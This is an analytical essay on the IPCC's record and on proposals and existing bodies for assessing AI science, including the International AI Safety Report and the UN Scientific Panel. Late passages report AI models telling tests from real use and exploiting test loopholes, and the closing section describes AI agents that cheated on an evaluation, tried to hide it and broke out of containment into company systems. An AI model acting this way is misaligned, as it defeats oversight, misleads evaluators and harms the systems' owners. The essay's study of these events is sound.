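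The IPCC's most embarrassing mistake appeared in the Asia chapter of its 2007 volume on impacts, which said there was a very high likelihood that the Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 if warming continued at its current rate. Many of these glaciers are hundreds of metres thick and could not melt that fast. The chapter took the date from a report by the campaign group WWF, which relied on a 1999 magazine article based on one glaciologist's remarks. The IPCC admitted the error in January 2010, almost three years after publication.

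Reviewers questioned the passage in draft, but the authors did not properly address their comments. The date was never in the Summary, so line-by-line approval did not catch it. The same volume also said that 55 per cent of the Netherlands lies below sea level. The correct figure is 26 per cent, and a Dutch government agency had supplied the wrong one.

Hicks and Ward recount that the IPCC invited the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to examine its procedures. In its August 2010 report, the council found the assessment process successful overall but thought its management had not kept up with its size. The council wanted review editors to make sure that authors answered serious objections, and it called for clearer rules on sources that had not been peer reviewed, a policy on conflicts of interest, and a quick way to correct errors. It also criticised the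 2007 impacts volume for expressing high confidence in statements that had little supporting evidence or were too vague to test.

The IPCC adopted much of this. The common guidance on uncertainty incorporated the council's points about confidence, and the IPCC (2011) revised its procedures for review and approval at a meeting in Kampala. The rulebook now has an annex on what literature authors may use and another on how to investigate a suspected error. No mistake as prominent as the glacier date has come to light since. The reforms are probably part of the reason, although authors who remember the scandal also have good reason to check a startling number.

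### Are the estimates too cautious?

The glacier date overstated the danger, but critics more often say that the IPCC understates it. "Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?" (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) argues that scientists worry more about being seen to exaggerate than about being seen as too cautious. A panel that needs agreement among many authors, and then among governments, may be more cautious still.

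The best evidence for the charge that the IPCC underestimates climate change is about sea level. Rahmstorf, Foster and Cazenave (2012) found that the sea had been rising by about 3.2 millimetres a year, compared with the IPCC's best estimate of 2. The 2007 report projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of this century, but left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica because scientists did not understand it well enough to give a number. Although the IPCC disclosed this, many readers took 59 centimetres as the worst case. Arctic sea ice also shrank faster than most models had projected.

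The main evidence against this criticism is the IPCC's record on temperature. The sea-level study found that warming had closely matched the IPCC's projections. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) checked 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007, including several from IPCC reports. They found 14 consistent with observed warming after adjusting for differences between assumed and actual emissions and other influences on the climate. The IPCC's first report projected too much warming, about 0.3°C a decade instead of nearer 0.2, largely because greenhouse gases built up more slowly than projected.

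The IPCC therefore seems to have been too cautious about ice but not about temperature. A general habit of caution would have made its temperature projections too low as well. A better explanation is that the IPCC underestimates processes its authors can't yet model, because its procedures favour results they can quantify. Mastrandrea and colleagues tried to correct this by asking authors to report unlikely but severe outcomes. The 2021 report did so, stating that a sea-level rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 could not be ruled out if emissions were very high.

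### Why a cycle takes six or seven years

The first assessment took less than two years, and the sixth took almost seven and a half. The sixth cycle began in October 2015, and governments agreed on a timetable for its first volume nearly two years later. Choosing authors for that volume took a few months, and drafting, review and approval took another three and a half years, until 2021. The volumes on impacts and mitigation followed in 2022, and the synthesis of all three in March 2023.

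The formal review periods account for only a few months of this. The authors spent much of the rest reading an enormous literature and replying to comments, alongside their regular jobs. The sixth cycle was also unusually busy because the panel produced three special reports and revised its methods for counting greenhouse gas emissions. The pandemic then forced the authors to meet online. At a 2024 meeting, governments considered replacing the big report with a series of shorter ones but kept the usual format, according to Carbon Brief.

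The seventh cycle began in July 2023, but governments still haven't agreed when to publish its three main volumes. They disagree about whether all three must be ready for the second global stocktake, which ends at a climate conference in November 2028. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists four timetables that governments were considering in October. Two would finish all three volumes by October 2028. Another would delay the mitigation volume until February 2029, and the slowest would also delay the impacts volume into 2029.

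India, Saudi Arabia, Russia, China and Kenya want more time. Joyce Kimutai, who represents Kenya at the IPCC, says a very fast process would not be inclusive. Scientists in poorer countries take longer to publish and find it harder to get time off for unpaid work, and small ministries would struggle to review several long drafts at once. The bureau chose the authors only in August 2025, so they would have less than three years to finish the first volume, compared with three and a half for its predecessor. Supporters of the faster schedule point out that this cycle has only one special report, and that the whole cycle would be about as long as the last two, at roughly six and a half years according to Climate Analytics (2025).

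Some of the slower camp's concerns are genuine, but they don't fully explain the dispute. The least developed countries have the fewest scientists and officials to spare, yet they are among those worried that the reports will miss the stocktake, according to Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026). Zambia suggested keeping the 2028 date while separating the review periods and giving poorer countries more support. Saudi Arabia and Russia are major oil and gas exporters and have little to gain from a strong stocktake. Kari de Pryck, who studies the IPCC at the University of Geneva, told Carbon Brief that "clearly, there is obstruction", though she also considers some of the comments on inclusivity legitimate.

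The IPCC decides by consensus, so a few governments can block a timetable that most others support. At a meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026, governments failed for the sixth time in a row to agree on a timetable, and they also failed to agree on a budget. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the meeting describes a "serious funding crisis". The United States, historically the panel's largest funder, had announced in January that it was withdrawing.

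Governments met again online in December and approved a budget for 2027, but put off deciding the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, had said that finishing all three volumes in time for the stocktake would require a decision by the end of 2026. The panel announced in a press release that it could continue its work, but Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the physical-science group, called the release "optimistic", even "misleading", because the work would go on under very difficult conditions.

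## The case for an AI counterpart to the IPCC

The IPCC remains a model for other panels, even though it can't agree on its own timetable. It influenced the design of IPBES, a similar body for biodiversity, and negotiators planning a panel on chemicals and waste have also looked to it, according to Hughes's *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel* (2025).

People who want an IPCC for AI hope that governments will again find it easier to act together once they accept the same facts, as they did on climate change. The OECD's *How the global community can come together to understand AI’s risks* retells that history. Scientists met in Villach, Austria, in 1980 and 1985 to discuss signs that people were warming the climate. The IPCC followed in 1988, and in 1995 it reported "a discernible human influence on global climate". In 1997 countries agreed on the emission limits of the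 Kyoto Protocol. Supporters of an AI counterpart disagree about how much of the IPCC to copy, and especially about whether governments should approve the findings.

### Canada and France's panel

President Macron proposed an international panel on AI in March 2018. In June, he and Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, called for a study group that could become a "global point of reference" for AI research (Government of Canada, *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence*, 2018). The mandate they proposed that December included industry alongside scientists, civil society and governments, according to the Prime Minister of Canada. Companies would therefore have had a more formal role than they have at the IPCC, where only governments are members.

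That same month, in the United Nations University article *AI & Global Governance*, Nicolas Miailhe (2018) argued for a panel that would supply "a solid base of facts and benchmarks". He thought AI, like climate change, was complex and uncertain, and he credited the IPCC with laying the foundation for the policies that led to the Paris Agreement. But he also wanted to fix some of its faults. Critics had complained that the IPCC's statements of certainty were imprecise and depended on value judgements. Miailhe also wanted more scrutiny of work published outside peer-reviewed journals, because in AI this included both careful reports by national academies and scaremongering.

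By May 2019 every other member of the G7 was interested in the Canadian and French plan, along with the EU, India and New Zealand. WIRED reported that the White House called the new body unnecessary bureaucracy whose excessive caution might slow AI development. The United States joined a year later. Its officials had apparently concluded that staying out would give China too much influence, according to Global Government Forum's *US abandons boycott of global AI partnership* (2020).

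By then the panel had become the Global Partnership on AI. Its 14 founding countries and the EU promised to support AI consistent with their "shared democratic values", according to the UK government's *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Canada had intended an analogue to the IPCC, according to Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI*. The partnership instead did its own research, and China and the United States were unlikely to agree on facts in a group based on democratic values. It joined forces with the OECD in July 2024 and now has 46 member countries and the EU, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*.

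### Scientists without diplomats

*We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*, by Mustafa Suleyman and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt (2023), revived the idea two weeks before the Bletchley summit. Their International Panel on AI Safety would tell governments which models exist, what they can do, who is using them and where the technology might be in three years. Computer scientists, rather than diplomats or political appointees, would lead it. It would do no primary research, like the IPCC, and would make no policy proposals. Suleyman and Schmidt expected this to keep the panel cheap and free of conflicts of interest.

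The proposed panel would copy the IPCC's scientific review but leave out line-by-line approval, the procedure that leads governments to accept the findings as their own.

Eight days later they and five co-authors, including Amodei, published a list of design principles, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar et al., 2023). The principles included stable funding, members from around the world and a narrow focus on safety and security. The panel would protect companies' intellectual property to make them comfortable sharing detailed information. Sharing would be voluntary, and if companies refused, the panel would collect what was already public.

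The panel would also use commonly agreed measures of AI progress and help produce them where none existed. Helping to produce them is hard to reconcile with staying out of research, because designing a good test of what a model can do is research, and often difficult. A panel that had designed a test would also find it harder to judge that test impartially.

At least two of the seven authors ran AI companies at the time, Amodei at Anthropic and Suleyman at Inflection. Hassabis of Google DeepMind also wanted a body like the IPCC as a first step towards regulation, according to International Business Times' *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis*. They may all have been sincere, but a panel that cannot regulate and depends on voluntary disclosure is also one of the least burdensome forms of oversight a developer could ask for.

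### Filling gaps in the evidence

The Commission on Frontier AI that Ho and colleagues proposed in 2023 would have a broader remit, assessing AI's dangers, how it could help poorer countries develop, and how regulation affects innovation. They argued that governments may need to act together on some dangers before any harm occurs, which is difficult while experts disagree about where the technology is heading.

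Because there was little research on advanced AI to review, the commission might hold conferences and publish research agendas to encourage more. It might also begin by writing a shared conceptual framework, as IPBES did, so that researchers who use different terms could combine their results.

Ho and colleagues raised doubts about their own proposal. Governments nominate experts to the IPCC, but an established scientific discipline limits how far they can distort the findings. AI has no comparable discipline, so a commission with members from many countries might fail to reach a meaningful consensus. Ho and colleagues suggested that less formal advisory panels might cope better with the pace of change.

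Geoff Mulgan, a professor at University College London, worked with a group of researchers on a Global AI Observatory that would gather much of the missing evidence itself. In the version Mulgan and Siddarth described in 2023, it would keep a database of incidents in a standard format and a register of the most important AI systems, and it might reward whistleblowers. Working groups would study the effects on jobs, education and other fields, and an annual report would include predictions. The observatory could also draft model laws, which is far more than the IPCC does. A government that disliked the model laws might come to distrust the observatory's facts.

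### Two reports instead of one

*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) argued that no single body could meet all the goals of these proposals. Governments are more likely to accept a report they helped to write, but involving all of them takes years. Many countries, including China and France, care at least as much about building an AI industry as about AI's dangers. A report only on dangers would frustrate them, but a broader one would give governments more to argue about. Using only peer-reviewed evidence makes a report more reliable but excludes much of the newest evidence, which companies hold privately.

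They therefore proposed two reports:

- The UN would run a process like the IPCC's, in which governments and scientists spend several years on a broad report about AI's risks and benefits.
- A separate organisation would publish a report on the risks of advanced AI at least once a year. Independent academics would control the text, and governments would do little more than endorse the questions.

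The authors rejected a lighter model for the UN based on its committee on atomic radiation, whose reports governments review but do not approve. That committee has only 31 member countries and studies a fairly stable science, while AI changes quickly and affects every country's economy and security. In *The Science of AI Is Too Important*, Pouget put the underlying view more bluntly, writing that "scientific independence is often a recipe for political irrelevance" on global issues. The UN later chose a panel with much less government involvement than he and his co-authors had recommended.

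None of the three hosts considered for the yearly report was ideal. The network of government AI safety institutes had technical staff but represented a small group of mostly rich countries. The OECD had long experience producing annual reports, but China was unlikely to join it as an equal partner. The International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies, was independent and inclusive but relied on funding for individual projects.

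Whoever hosted the report would need companies' private data. Under the proposal, trusted intermediaries would collect test results and usage figures from developers, then combine and anonymise them before publication. This might persuade companies that fear exposing secrets to competitors, but the law would still have to require reporting from companies that fear the report's conclusions.

The two reports would also have to work together. The UN could formally request the yearly report as an input, but the authors didn't want the UN to depend on that report alone, since some governments might feel excluded. They pointed out that a good report can be influential without a formal arrangement. The British government's 2006 Stern Review on the economics of climate change informed the UN's work because it was well regarded.

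### A conference instead of a panel

In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) argued that the main thing AI still lacked was a process for scientists who disagree to work out what they could agree on. The International AI Safety Report, in his view, already summarised the evidence well. He thought NeurIPS, the leading conference on AI research, should provide that process. More than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024, so it could draw on far more researchers than any appointed panel.

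He suggested some cheap trials. NeurIPS could set up a year-round working group, invite papers that try to resolve disputes, and hold debates. Surveys of the audience before and after each debate would show whether it had moved researchers closer to agreement.

One dispute he wanted the body to address is how laws should decide which models to cover. A US executive order under President Biden required reports on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Some researchers think such thresholds work if governments design them carefully, others consider computing power a poor guide to danger, and others would use it only alongside other measures. Statistics on how people use a model might reveal more about its risks, but they are harder to obtain. Researchers could agree on how to weigh accuracy against ease of measurement even if they disagreed about how dangerous AI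 is.

This is a sensible way to make progress on technical questions. Bommasani is less persuasive when he expects that a process that convinces AI scientists will also convince policymakers, because a minister in Beijing or Washington takes no part in the conference and need not accept its conclusions. NeurIPS also depends heavily on AI companies for funding, and their staff help run it. He would handle this in much the same way as the conference handles reviewers' conflicts of interest. But a reviewer with a conflict can step aside from one paper, whereas a large share of the field works for companies with an interest in AI policy.

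Bommasani also warned that several parallel consensus processes may fragment opinion. If two panels reach different conclusions about the same danger, a government can cite whichever suits it. Pouget and colleagues reduce this risk by giving their two reports different scopes, but both would cover advanced AI.

### The case against

The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, opposed creating an IPCC for AI. Its *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake* summarises a Forbes article by its senior fellow James Broughel. He argued that the IPCC exaggerates risks and plays down uncertainty and good news, that scientists feel pressure to conform, and that governments can fill author teams with ideological allies. He also feared that an AI panel could end up approving models before their release.

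The IPCC's record on temperature gives little support to the charge that it is too pessimistic, and its record on sea level suggests the opposite. A preprint by Galiani and colleagues may support the charge better. According to Pielke's *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?*, the preprint found that the Summary for Policymakers makes more extreme claims than the underlying chapters. Pielke calls the finding preliminary because the data are not yet available. Even if the finding is correct, critics who call the IPCC too cautious could also be right, because the Summary could overstate chapters that underestimate how fast the ice will melt.

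Broughel's worry about author teams is stronger for AI than for climate, given the lack of an established discipline that Ho and colleagues describe. His worry about pre-release approval confuses the proposed panel with the separate agreement by companies at Bletchley to let governments test their models. Suleyman and colleagues wanted to keep the panel out of regulation. The worry still has some basis, because a legislature could later write the panel's findings into law.

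Broughel's colleague Jessica Melugin went further in an article for Fox News, objecting that political representatives help write the IPCC's final reports. That is a reason to drop the line-by-line procedure, as Suleyman and Schmidt had done. She also doubted that China or the EU would judge American companies fairly, because China was racing the United States for supremacy in AI and the EU had fined Google and Meta billions of dollars. This is her best argument, because a shared account of the facts is little use if the main rivals suspect each other of slanting it.

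Her last objection was the "knowledge problem", the idea that no small group can gather and plan around everything that engineers, users and entrepreneurs know. She concluded that markets would handle AI better than expert panels. The knowledge problem is a serious objection to central planning, but a panel that reports test results isn't planning anything. The objection applies better to forecasts, which several of the proposals would include.

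### Six premises

The different designs share an argument that needs six premises. Suppose a panel finds that leading models substantially help a beginner make a dangerous virus.

1. **Outside experts can see the evidence.** If the most capable models are unreleased and their test results private, the panel may reach the wrong answer.
2. **Findings stay true long enough to be used.** A minister who reads the report a year later should not be relying on results from obsolete models.
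3. **Experts can state them in shared measures with honest uncertainty.** "Substantially" has to mean roughly the same thing in every study, and the panel has to convey how sure it is.
4. **Parties with a stake do not control the result.** Neither a developer nor a government that wants to protect its developers can soften the finding.
5. **The governments that matter accept it.** These are chiefly the governments with power over the leading developers, above all the United States and China.
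6. **Acceptance changes decisions.** Somebody tightens a safeguard or changes a law who would not otherwise have done so.

A plan can rely less on one assumption by relying more on another. For instance, a panel that updates its findings every few months doesn't need each finding to stay valid for years.

| Proposal | Relies most on | Tries to do without |
|---|---|---|
| Miailhe | Acceptance by governments (5) that leads to policy (6) | None of the six |
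| Suleyman and colleagues | Companies sharing evidence voluntarily (1); independent scientists (4) | Government approval of the text (part of 5); existing measures (part of 3) |
| Ho and colleagues | A buffer between experts and politicians (4); broad acceptance (5) | An existing common framework (part of 3) |
| Mulgan and Siddarth | Support from the major governments (5) | Evidence that others have already published (part of 1); long-lasting findings (2) |
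| Pouget and colleagues, UN report | Long-lasting findings (2); acceptance (5) | Full independence from governments (part of 4) |
| Pouget and colleagues, yearly report | Company data through intermediaries (1); independence (4) | Long-lasting findings (2); government approval (part of 5) |
| Bommasani | Agreement among researchers (3); rules on conflicts of interest (4) | A formal role for governments (part of 5) |

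Everyone relies on the last premise, that governments will act on what they learn. Most of the proposals go no further than informing them. Broughel, who calls the panel a historic mistake, also assumes that governments would listen to it, since a report that everyone ignored could do little harm.

The hardest problem is getting governments to accept the findings without letting interested parties control them. Oweke, who previously negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that too much government involvement can make the science less credible, while complete isolation can make it useless to policymakers. Participants in a workshop reported in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) expected developers to add to the pressure, because developers also have strong reasons to present risks conservatively.

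The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposes a compromise. Experts would draft an annual report, and a council of governments could add footnotes recording dissent. The council could also amend the wording by a two-thirds vote on each change, and it could approve the whole report by the same majority if it failed to reach consensus. In a council of 60, it would take 21 governments to block a report, whereas at the IPCC a handful can hold one up. The rule would make deadlock less likely, but it would also make political editing easier, because 40 governments could vote to soften a finding over the objections of the other 20.

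## The two assessment bodies that now exist

Governments have created two bodies to assess the science of AI, and neither needs government approval for its text. The International AI Safety Report grew out of the 2023 Bletchley summit and focuses on the dangers of the most capable systems. The UN Scientific Panel, which the General Assembly set up in 2025, covers a wider range of topics, from medical translation to AI agents that escape their developers' control. Pouget and colleagues had wanted the UN to run a slow process in which governments approved the text, alongside a faster report by independent academics. Both existing bodies are closer to the faster report.

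### How the International AI Safety Report works

The governments at the Bletchley summit wanted an evidence base on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform many different tasks. The UK government commissioned the International AI Safety Report, and its AI Security Institute hosts the secretariat, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

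Yoshua Bengio, the chair, is ultimately responsible for the contents. The second edition had 34 writers, including him. Most work at universities, research institutes or non-profits, and none works at an AI developer (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). PR Newswire credits more than 100 experts with writing the report, but most of them advised the writers or reviewed drafts.

Outside specialists comment on early drafts first. The writers then combine the chapters and send the whole text to government nominees, 24 senior advisers, companies and civil society organisations. The advisers disagree about a good deal. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, while Arvind Narayanan argues that it is a normal technology whose effects will take decades to unfold. The writers have to consider objections from both but don't have to accept them.

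The government nominees sit on an Expert Advisory Panel. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated one member (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The 29 countries include China but not the United States. Nominees need not be diplomats; Australia's was Liming Zhu, a research director at the national science agency (Australian Department of Industry, *Second key update*, 2025).

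These advisers provide "technical feedback only". They can point out a wrong figure, suggest a missing study or argue that a sentence claims too much. The writers incorporate such comments "where appropriate" and have full discretion over the result. So advisers can't delay publication by refusing to agree, or strike out an unwelcome finding, as delegates did when they removed figures from the IPCC's 2014 mitigation Summary.

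The drawback of this independence is that the report does not commit governments to anything. Under its disclaimer, it doesn't necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. A negotiator who attacks one of its findings can say that his government only nominated an adviser. He couldn't say that about an IPCC Summary, because his own delegation would have approved it.

Companies take part as reviewers on the same terms. Eighteen commented on the 2026 edition, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google (through Google DeepMind) and Meta. Google and Meta later did not join the Paris Call. The list includes no Chinese developer, nor does it include Amazon, xAI or Mistral. Commenting takes a company very little effort, and it can correct mistakes about its own products before publication. It can also argue for gentler wording. The published report names the reviewers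 but does not print their comments or the writers' replies, so readers can't check for such requests as they can with an IPCC report.

### Why it added updates

The first edition went out of date quickly. In October 2025 the team published a short Key Update on capabilities and risks, which Bengio called a "bridge" to the next full report, according to AAP's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*. The team had concluded that a yearly report could not keep up with a field "advancing far too fast", a phrase from an article it wrote at the time, quoted in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

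A second update, on technical safeguards and risk management, followed in November. According to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, the number of companies with a risk management framework had more than doubled during 2025, but it was uncertain how well the frameworks worked in practice.

The updates avoid the choice the IPCC has struggled with between a thorough report that arrives late and a quick one that leaves things out. A full edition can take about a year (planning for the second began in February 2025), but an update can cover one subject in the meantime. However, the updates make the assessment a little harder to cite, because a minister who relies on the last full edition has to check whether an update has replaced the passage she wants.

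### What the 2026 edition found

The second edition has 220 pages and 1,451 references, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). One of its main findings is that AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, had improved sharply at programming. They could reliably complete some tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The same systems still failed at tasks that look easier, such as counting the objects in a picture.

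In its own version of the press release, the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report (2026) gives a higher figure, saying that leading systems can complete some programming tasks that would take a person "multiple hours". Both figures could be right, because a system that finishes a three-hour task only half the time can do such tasks, but not reliably. Still, someone who reads only the press release will see a figure several times larger.

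The second finding is that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help a novice develop biological weapons. This is far from showing that a model does help novices. Adding the safeguards anyway seems sensible, but headline writers could easily report the danger as demonstrated.

The most awkward finding is that models increasingly distinguished tests from real use and exploited loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability might go unnoticed until after release. This also weakens the evidence for other parts of the report, since much of what anyone knows about these models comes from testing them.

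The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, describes governments as facing an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may lock in rules that don't work, but if it waits for conclusive evidence, the harm may already have happened. The report makes no policy recommendations, so it leaves that choice to governments.

### How it words uncertainty

IPCC authors use terms with fixed meanings to express uncertainty, while Bengio and colleagues express most of theirs in ordinary words. For instance, they write that it is "plausible" that progress could slow or stop, continue at its present rate, or accelerate dramatically in the years to 2030. Those three possibilities cover nearly every outcome, and they don't say there which one they think is most likely.

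It does explain that shortages of data or energy could slow progress, and that AI systems that speed up AI research could accelerate it. A minister could use this to decide what to watch, such as the supply of electricity to data centres or the share of research that companies have automated, but not how much to spend on preparing for each outcome.

The 2026 edition also uses scenarios from the OECD and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that collects predictions from experts and practised forecasters. These are more specific, but a forecaster's probability is different from the report writers' own judgement of how good the evidence is.

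Authors can use the IPCC's confidence scale even when nobody knows the odds and vague wording may be the honest choice. A similar scale would have let readers of the Safety Report see at a glance that the evidence on AI and programming is much firmer than the evidence on AI and biological weapons.

### Whether there will be a third edition

The first full edition appeared shortly before the international AI summit in Paris, and the second shortly before the one in India. At the Indian summit, Bengio pledged continued support for assessments of this kind, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026), but by early December 2026 no plan or date for a 2027 edition appeared to be public.

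The uncertainty arises partly because no treaty obliges anyone to produce the report. It depends heavily on the British government, which commissioned it and hosts the secretariat. That arrangement was set up quickly and could also end quickly if a future minister decided that the UN was now doing the job.

### The UN Scientific Panel

The UN's body has a firmer legal basis. On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and an annual meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The idea came from the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, on which Microsoft's Natasha Crampton served. Minkara (2026) recounts that after nearly a year's work, the advisory body's members concluded that international discussions lacked a shared factual basis.

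The panel reviews existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. It must produce an annual report and present it at the Global Dialogue, and it may issue shorter thematic briefs when it sees a need. The annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel could report that compulsory incident reporting had made flying safer, but it could not urge governments to require the same of AI developers. At the panel's first meeting, in March 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres contrasted its scientific role with the advisory body's policy work, according to the United Nations' *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*.

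The resolution limits the panel to non-military matters. This excludes autonomous weapons, and the panel also takes it to exclude the military side of chemical and biological risks. It can therefore study whether AI might help a terrorist, but not an army, make a pathogen. The two cases are hard to separate in practice, because the same model could presumably help both.

The General Assembly appointed the 40 members from the Secretary-General's shortlist in February 2026, over American objections. *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause 'Catastrophic Harm'* (Shein, 2026) reports that there were more than 2,600 candidates from 140 countries. The members' three-year terms end on 11 February 2029. China, Germany and the United States have two members each, and another 34 countries have one.

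Some members work for companies, but all serve in a personal capacity and have promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. They elected as co-chairs Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. The panel must assess AI's effects on elections and public trust, so it may well benefit from having a journalist as co-chair, though the IPCC would have little use for one.

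### What governments can and can't control

The IPCC is an organisation of governments that commissions reports from scientists, while the UN panel consists of the scientists themselves. No assembly of member states sets the panel's procedures or approves the outlines or text of its reports, and its findings are "not subject to UN review or approval", according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026). A few governments therefore cannot delay a report by refusing to agree on its timetable, as has happened at the IPCC since 2024.

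Governments still have ways to influence the panel. They chose its members and will presumably choose the next group in 2029. The panel has also said it will take the outcomes of the Global Dialogue into account and is ready to take on tasks that member states set. Donors fund the panel, and for the first report they were the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation. A UN office runs the secretariat, though the staff who help with drafting take direction on substance only from the panel.

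In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) consider these arrangements too vague. They point out that the panel named its donors but not the amount or conditions of each donation, and that its first report contained no declarations of members' interests. They also want to know how the panel decides what to write when its members disagree. They stress that none of this is evidence that anyone has captured the panel.

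When they wrote in July, they also didn't know whether governments could filter the panel's findings. The September statement about UN review largely answers that, but their other questions remain reasonable. The governments that the panel advises mostly don't know its members, so a published list of its funders and its members' employers will persuade more of them than an assurance of independence. The IPCC learned this in 2010, when reviewers told it to adopt a conflict-of-interest policy after more than twenty years without one.

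### The preliminary report of July 2026

The panel met for the first time in March and published a preliminary report on 1 July, in time for the first Global Dialogue in Geneva. Its members held a three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes the result as a "broad consensus", which no member has to endorse in every detail.

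The panel's main conclusion is that AI's capabilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. One study cited in the report found that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete had been doubling every four to seven months. Nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems. The panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions, and it found growing evidence that they sometimes don't.

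A second group of findings concerns who has AI and who it works for. The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has another 15 per cent. Most countries cannot build or even inspect the leading systems, which may also work badly in their languages. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned a sentence about intravenous antibiotics into one about intravenous insecticides.

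The panel also reviewed more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, from laws to voluntary codes, and concluded that their effectiveness is rarely measured. This applies to much of what companies have promised each other and the White House, so even a detailed framework may give no way to tell whether it has prevented an accident.

The most useful part of the panel's report may be its account of what remains unknown. The panel couldn't say with confidence whether the time workers save on particular tasks will make whole economies more productive, or how AI will affect employment. It judged that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop biological agents, but that the size of the danger is poorly understood. Similarly, the Safety Report describes companies that could not rule the danger out. Neither body has concluded that today's models would enable a beginner to start a pandemic.

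The panel mostly kept to its non-prescriptive mandate. But it called for more sustained dialogue between developers, governments and scientists, and named a UN-based platform as "one promising option" for hosting it. That comes close to a recommendation, and it favours the organisation that created the panel. The idea may be good, but a government that dislikes the UN will treat it as evidence of the panel's sympathies.

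Speakers at the launch went further than the report. In the press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), Ressa judged the risks "to societies, to security, and to our species" too high. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN official who coordinates the secretariat, described the realities documented in the report as "independently verified". "Independently reviewed" would have been accurate, because the panel had reviewed other people's research, much of it by AI developers, and had not repeated any experiments.

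The panel's report has had less outside scrutiny than an IPCC volume or the Safety Report. In its account of how the report was written, the panel describes its members' own meetings and leaves wider consultation with external experts for later, so the label "preliminary" is fair. The panel expects its first comprehensive report in 2027, in time for the second Global Dialogue in New York that May, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* web page.

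### The brief on the Hugging Face incident

The panel issued its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026, as world leaders gathered for the General Assembly. It concerned events between May and July, when AI agents in training and testing at OpenAI got past the restrictions meant to contain them and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems, without a human directing the individual steps. The panel relied on the two companies' disclosures, an investigation by the testing organisation METR, and wider research. The brief therefore depends on the companies' account of events, as interpreted by scientists who work for neither company.

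According to the panel's press release, the brief separates what the incident shows from what might happen later. The record shows that agents cheated on an evaluation, tried to hide it and gained access to systems they should not have reached, and that ordinary security precautions failed. The panel then examines how the same mechanisms could cause greater harm in more capable agents. It presents this as a possible path and gives no probability or date.

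The panel counts control as lost when people can't rely on being able to steer, limit or stop an autonomous AI system. The incident was not a permanent loss of control, since people stopped it. The panel's central conclusion is that stopping it gives no assurance that people could stop more capable agents. The panel also does not treat uncertainty about the future as a sign that these systems will remain controllable.

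Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the brief's distinction between two kinds of failure, which explains why more capability could make matters worse. A system may give a wrong answer because it lacks knowledge or makes a random mistake, and a more competent system will do so less often. But if a system is pursuing a goal that conflicts with what its users want, extra competence helps it pursue that goal. The panel places the OpenAI agents in the second category, which it calls misalignment.

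One could say, less dramatically, that the agents were given the task of doing well in an evaluation and found an illicit way to do it, rather like the imaginary cleaning robot of 2016 that disabled its own vision. On this view, they had an ordinary goal and no scruples about how to reach it. The panel's press release instead describes training methods that can lead agents "to adopt goals of their own". The difference may not matter much to people who have to contain the agents, because in either case a cleverer agent would find more loopholes and hide its actions better. It matters more to researchers, who would look for different remedies in each case.

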